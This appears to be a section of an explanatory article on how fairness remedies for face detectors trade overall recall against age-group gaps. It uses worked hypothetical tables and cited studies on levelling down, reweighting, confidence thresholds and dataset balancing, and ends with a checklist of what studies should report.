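A remedy can lower overall recall (the share of all faces found) while raising group-average recall (the unweighted mean of the groups' recalls). Suppose 95% of the test faces belong to younger people and 5% to older people. The table compares a hypothetical detector before and after each of two remedies that narrow its age gap.

| Detector | Recall, younger | Recall, older | Gap | Overall recall | Group-average recall |
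|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.795 | 0.75 |
| Remedy A | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.7885 | 0.775 |
| Remedy B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.757 | 0.73 |

In a test with 10,000 faces, remedy A finds 30 more older people and 95 fewer younger ones. Overall recall falls because every face has equal weight in it, but the group average rises because each older face has 19 times the weight of a younger one. Remedy B finds 380 fewer younger people and no additional older ones, so both figures fall.

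Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, treat the choice of average as a choice of weight, λ, for one group's error. If that group makes up 90% of the population, a λ of 0.9 gives the overall error and 0.5 gives the group average, but a developer could also choose a value in between. In the example, remedy A beats the baseline whenever the weight on younger people is below 6/7 (about 0.86), while remedy B doesn't beat it at any weight.

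### Levelling down

Remedy B narrows the gap only by making the better served group worse off, which is called levelling down. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that many fairness methods go further and lower accuracy for both groups, narrowing the gap because the better served group loses more.

In one study, researchers trained networks to recognise attributes such as glasses in celebrity photographs, and compared accuracy for men and women. They tested ordinary training against oversampling, adversarial training, penalties on the gap and several other methods, averaging the results over 13 attributes. Every existing method lowered accuracy for the worse-served group. Only the researchers' own two methods, which add synthetic images, raised it. But those two methods also lowered the true positive rate, which corresponds to a detector's recall,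 so they may not improve face detection.

Zietlow and colleagues attribute the failures to the size of modern networks. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, leaving almost no gap between groups on those images. A penalty on the training gap therefore gives the network little information about how to do better on new photographs. The penalty can still shrink the gap by making the network less accurate, because a network that guesses at random has no gap.

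This explanation probably applies less to face detectors, which can't fit the tiny and blurred faces in WIDER FACE perfectly, so a gap between groups can remain even on the training data. Levelling down also isn't inevitable, since Yang and colleagues' best result for age narrowed the spread while slightly raising group-average recall, so recall must have risen for at least one age group.

The group that loses can also be a minority. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated tables of patient-like data in which 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority had some condition. They weighted each record by

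w = share expected if group and condition were unrelated / share observed.

When the minority makes up 20% of the data, reweighting gives its members who have the condition a weight of about 0.79. The model therefore predicts the condition less often for the minority, and the minority's miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 minority members. This increase accounted for roughly three quarters of the narrowing in the miss-rate gap. Overall accuracy barely changed, so it did not reveal the extra misses.

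These weights wouldn't work for a face detector, because they depend on how often each group has each label, and every face has the same label, whatever the person's age. But a small group can have the highest recall in face detection too, as people aged 18 and under do in WIDER FACE. If they make up 5% of the test faces and their recall falls from 0.85 to 0.80, overall recall drops by only 0.25 percentage points.

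### When a loss to the majority is justified

The case against levelling down comes from political philosophy. If equality were all that mattered, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement, which most people find absurd. *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* (Gustafsson, 2020) points out that most egalitarians avoid this conclusion because they also value whatever is being distributed.

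For a detector, such a mixed view could score each remedy as

overall recall − k × age gap,

where k is the importance of equality. Remedy A beats the baseline if k is above about 0.09. Remedy B needs a k above 0.95, which means giving up almost a full point of overall recall to narrow the gap by one point. Someone could hold that view, but few developers would.

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, but they don't value equality in itself. They would see no reason to choose remedy B, because no older person gains. Remedy A is worthwhile if finding one more older face matters at least 3.2 times as much as finding one more younger face (95 divided by 30). That weighting seems reasonable if the detector controls access to a service and older people already have the most trouble getting in.

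Other people object mainly to how a gap arose. If a company never bothered to collect photographs of older people, they may think the company owes older people a better detector, even if overall recall falls. That is a good argument for remedy A, but remedy B wouldn't give older people a better detector.

Both sides can therefore accept some loss to the majority. They disagree about whether a smaller gap is worth anything when nobody gains from it. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error on the worst served group, and remedy B is no improvement by that measure. Fallah and colleagues also count the gap. Under their definition, one model beats another only if it is at least as good for each group and on the gap, and strictly better on at least one of these. The baseline doesn't beat remedy B, because B has the smaller gap. Remedy A does beat B, so a developer who could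 have A should never choose B.

All of this assumes that people benefit when a detector finds them. People may not benefit when a surveillance camera detects them, so the group with the highest recall may be the one with reason to object.

### When a trade-off has to arise

If a detector already has the highest overall recall that its design and training data allow, it can find more older faces only by missing at least as many younger ones that it used to find. Small networks are more likely to have this trade-off because they have fewer parameters to fit both groups.

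But few detectors are likely to be at that limit. Their developers minimise a loss instead of maximising recall, and train on whatever mix of ages the web provided. Rolf and colleagues' formula implies that even a developer who cares only about overall error should give a small group more than its natural share of the training data. If older people have less than that in a detector's training data, increasing their share may raise recall both for them and overall.

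Balancing the groups by discarding data creates an unnecessary trade-off between narrowing the gap and keeping overall accuracy. Under the simplified formula from earlier, error = 0.05 + 2/√n, a detector trained on 10,000 younger faces and 400 older ones finds 93% of younger faces and 85% of older ones. Discarding 9,600 younger faces would close the gap by lowering recall for younger faces to 85%, with no improvement for older ones. Collecting 9,600 more older faces would instead raise recall for older faces to 93%, though the developer would have to pay for the photographs and labels.

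With a fixed labelling budget, every older face that annotators label takes the place of a younger one. Fallah and colleagues study how to divide such a budget when one linear model serves two groups. If the groups are similar, the developer should collect more data from the group whose data vary more and which has more weight in the average used to measure overall performance. If the groups are very different, the split should be closer to even. A face detector isn't a linear model, but the result shows that the developer should decide how to weight the groups in that average before paying for labels.

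Zietlow and colleagues found examples both with and without a trade-off between narrowing the gap and overall accuracy. In a test with 10,000 training images that compared men and women, adding synthetic images raised accuracy from 85.68% to 85.91% for the group with lower accuracy and from 89.41% to 89.58% overall.

The result was different when training used 160,000 images and men and women were further split into four groups by whether they had the attribute. Concentrating the synthetic images on the weakest group raised its accuracy from 61.74% to 68.06%, but overall accuracy fell from 87.37% to 85.77%.

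Everyone in each of those four groups had the same correct answer. A network can always do better on such a group by giving that answer more often, but it then does worse on people with the other answer. Age groups in face detection are similar, because every member is a face. A detector can find more of them by accepting more boxes, but it then also accepts more false ones, which neither kind of average recall counts.

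### Lowering the confidence threshold

The simplest way to accept more boxes is to lower the confidence threshold, which requires no training. The table uses the earlier example, where the log-odds of the scores average 2 for younger people and 1 for older people, with a standard deviation of 1. The assumed counts are 950 younger faces, 50 older faces and 10,000 background boxes. Log-odds for the background boxes average −3, with the same standard deviation.

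| Threshold | Recall, younger | Recall, older | Gap in points | False boxes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 84% | 14 | 14 | 99% |
| 0.4 | 99% | 92% | 7 | 47 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 97% | 3 | 157 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 99% | 1 | 533 | 65% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 almost closes the gap without missing any more faces, but a third of the boxes are then false. Software that blurs faces for privacy might tolerate blurring a few other objects by mistake, but the false boxes might be unacceptable in a system that sends every box to a human reviewer.

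A retrained detector can narrow the gap in the same way if training has simply raised all its scores. Zietlow and colleagues similarly warn about judging classifiers by the true positive rate of the worst-served group, because a classifier can raise that rate by producing more false positives.

False detections have no age, so *FACET* (2023), a computer vision benchmark, discusses assigning them the traits of the person in the photograph. That might make sense when the photograph shows one person, but not when it shows several.

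The best recent evidence on thresholds comes from pedestrian detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians, grouped by pose and by which joints were hidden, not by age. With no threshold, the general detector YOLOv12-X missed 5.5% of pedestrians, and its miss rate was 4.6 points higher for people with their legs together than for others. At a threshold of 0.75, it missed 51.3% and the gap was 15.7 points. Gaps mostly widened as the threshold rose, but the gap for a smaller version of the detector shrank from 13.8 points at 0.5 to 12.6 at 0.75, where it missed 62% of all pedestrians.

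Detectors with lower miss rates generally had smaller gaps, and Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest gaps. A developer who can switch to a better detector may therefore be able to narrow the gaps without losing overall accuracy.

Fine-tuning the smaller YOLOv12 on pedestrian photographs gave a less clear result, because the effect on overall accuracy depended on the score threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%, while the gap between people with a hidden left ankle and those with a visible one fell from 32.7 to 20.9 points. If 39% of left ankles were hidden, the average for all joints, the miss rate fell from about 40% to 36% for people with hidden ankles and rose from about 7% to 15% for those with visible ones. With no threshold, fine-tuning lowered the overall miss rate from 5.9% to 3.4% and also narrowed most of the gaps.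 Fine-tuning changes the scores, so the same threshold can be stricter for one version than for the other. Khoshkdahan and colleagues don't report the number of false boxes at each threshold, which would have allowed a fairer comparison.

There appear to be no published curves of this kind for face detectors by age.

### A separate threshold for each age

Lowering the threshold only for older people would add fewer false boxes than lowering it for everyone. But the program scores boxes without age information, so it would have to keep all the low-scoring boxes, estimate an age for each and then apply that age's threshold. An age classifier also assigns ages to boxes that contain no face, such as a box around a cushion, and any background it classified as old would get the lower threshold.

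*Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* describes a method that sets a separate threshold for each group in software that spots AI-generated faces. It tries thresholds in steps of 0.01 and keeps the combination that gives the worst-served group the highest accuracy. Another version groups similar-looking faces automatically, so it doesn't need demographic labels. Both versions start with a face that other software has already found. The rule would also fail if applied directly to face detection. Every member of an age group is a face, so a threshold of zero would always give the best result unless the developer also limited the number of false boxes.

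Separate thresholds can also make published results misleading. According to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, most face recognition papers report accuracy with a different threshold for each group, although real systems need a single one. This hides any gap caused by one group's scores being lower.

### Which groups lost with BalancedFace

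*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* uses its combined dataset, *BalancedFace*, to provide a rare comparison by age, though for gender classification. The table shows the percentage of people in each group whose gender the classifier got right with each set of training data.

| Group | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 3–9 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 80.2 |
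| Boys 3–9 | 65.0 | 52.4 | 54.8 |
| Women 20–29 | 89.1 | 83.8 | 81.9 |
| Men 20–29 | 84.5 | 68.9 | 73.0 |
| Women 40–49 | 79.5 | 72.4 | 72.1 |
| Men 40–49 | 91.0 | 83.5 | 82.9 |
| Women 60–69 | 68.0 | 57.9 | 63.2 |
| Men 60–69 | 93.5 | 88.4 | 85.5 |

Compared with FairFace, BalancedFace resembles remedy A. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points for women in their sixties and 4.1 for men in their twenties, but fell by 3.1 for girls and 2.9 for men in their sixties. The unweighted average of the eight groups rose by 0.4 points, although overall accuracy fell slightly.

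Compared with UTKFace, BalancedFace looks more like levelling down. The gap between women in their twenties and women in their sixties was 18.7 points with BalancedFace and 21.1 with UTKFace, but all eight groups did worse with BalancedFace. The study describes the lower overall accuracy as "more honest and inclusive" on the ground that the other datasets favour majority groups, but that doesn't explain why the smaller groups in the table also did better with UTKFace.

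This may be because the three classifiers were apparently tested on different images. BalancedFace was also the only dataset with results for children under three (about 68% correct) and people aged 70 or over (72% of women and 80% of men). A classifier trained on it may be more useful for those ages, but there is nothing to compare these figures with. To measure how much balancing reduces overall accuracy, the researchers would have to test all three classifiers on the same photographs.

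### What a study has to report

Readers can judge a trade-off in face detection only if the study reports four things:

- **Recall for each age group, before and after the remedy.** A smaller spread doesn't show who gained. Moussi and colleagues give recall for each sex, which is how readers can tell that their smallest gap came from finding fewer women.
- **Overall recall and the number of test faces in each group.** With these, readers can calculate the group average or apply weights of their own.
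- **False boxes.** The study should compare versions of the detector at thresholds that produce equal numbers of them, or show the results across a range of thresholds.
- **Variation across training runs.** Moussi and colleagues average three runs but don't report how much they differed. If recall for older people has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points. A gain of 1 point could then easily be chance.
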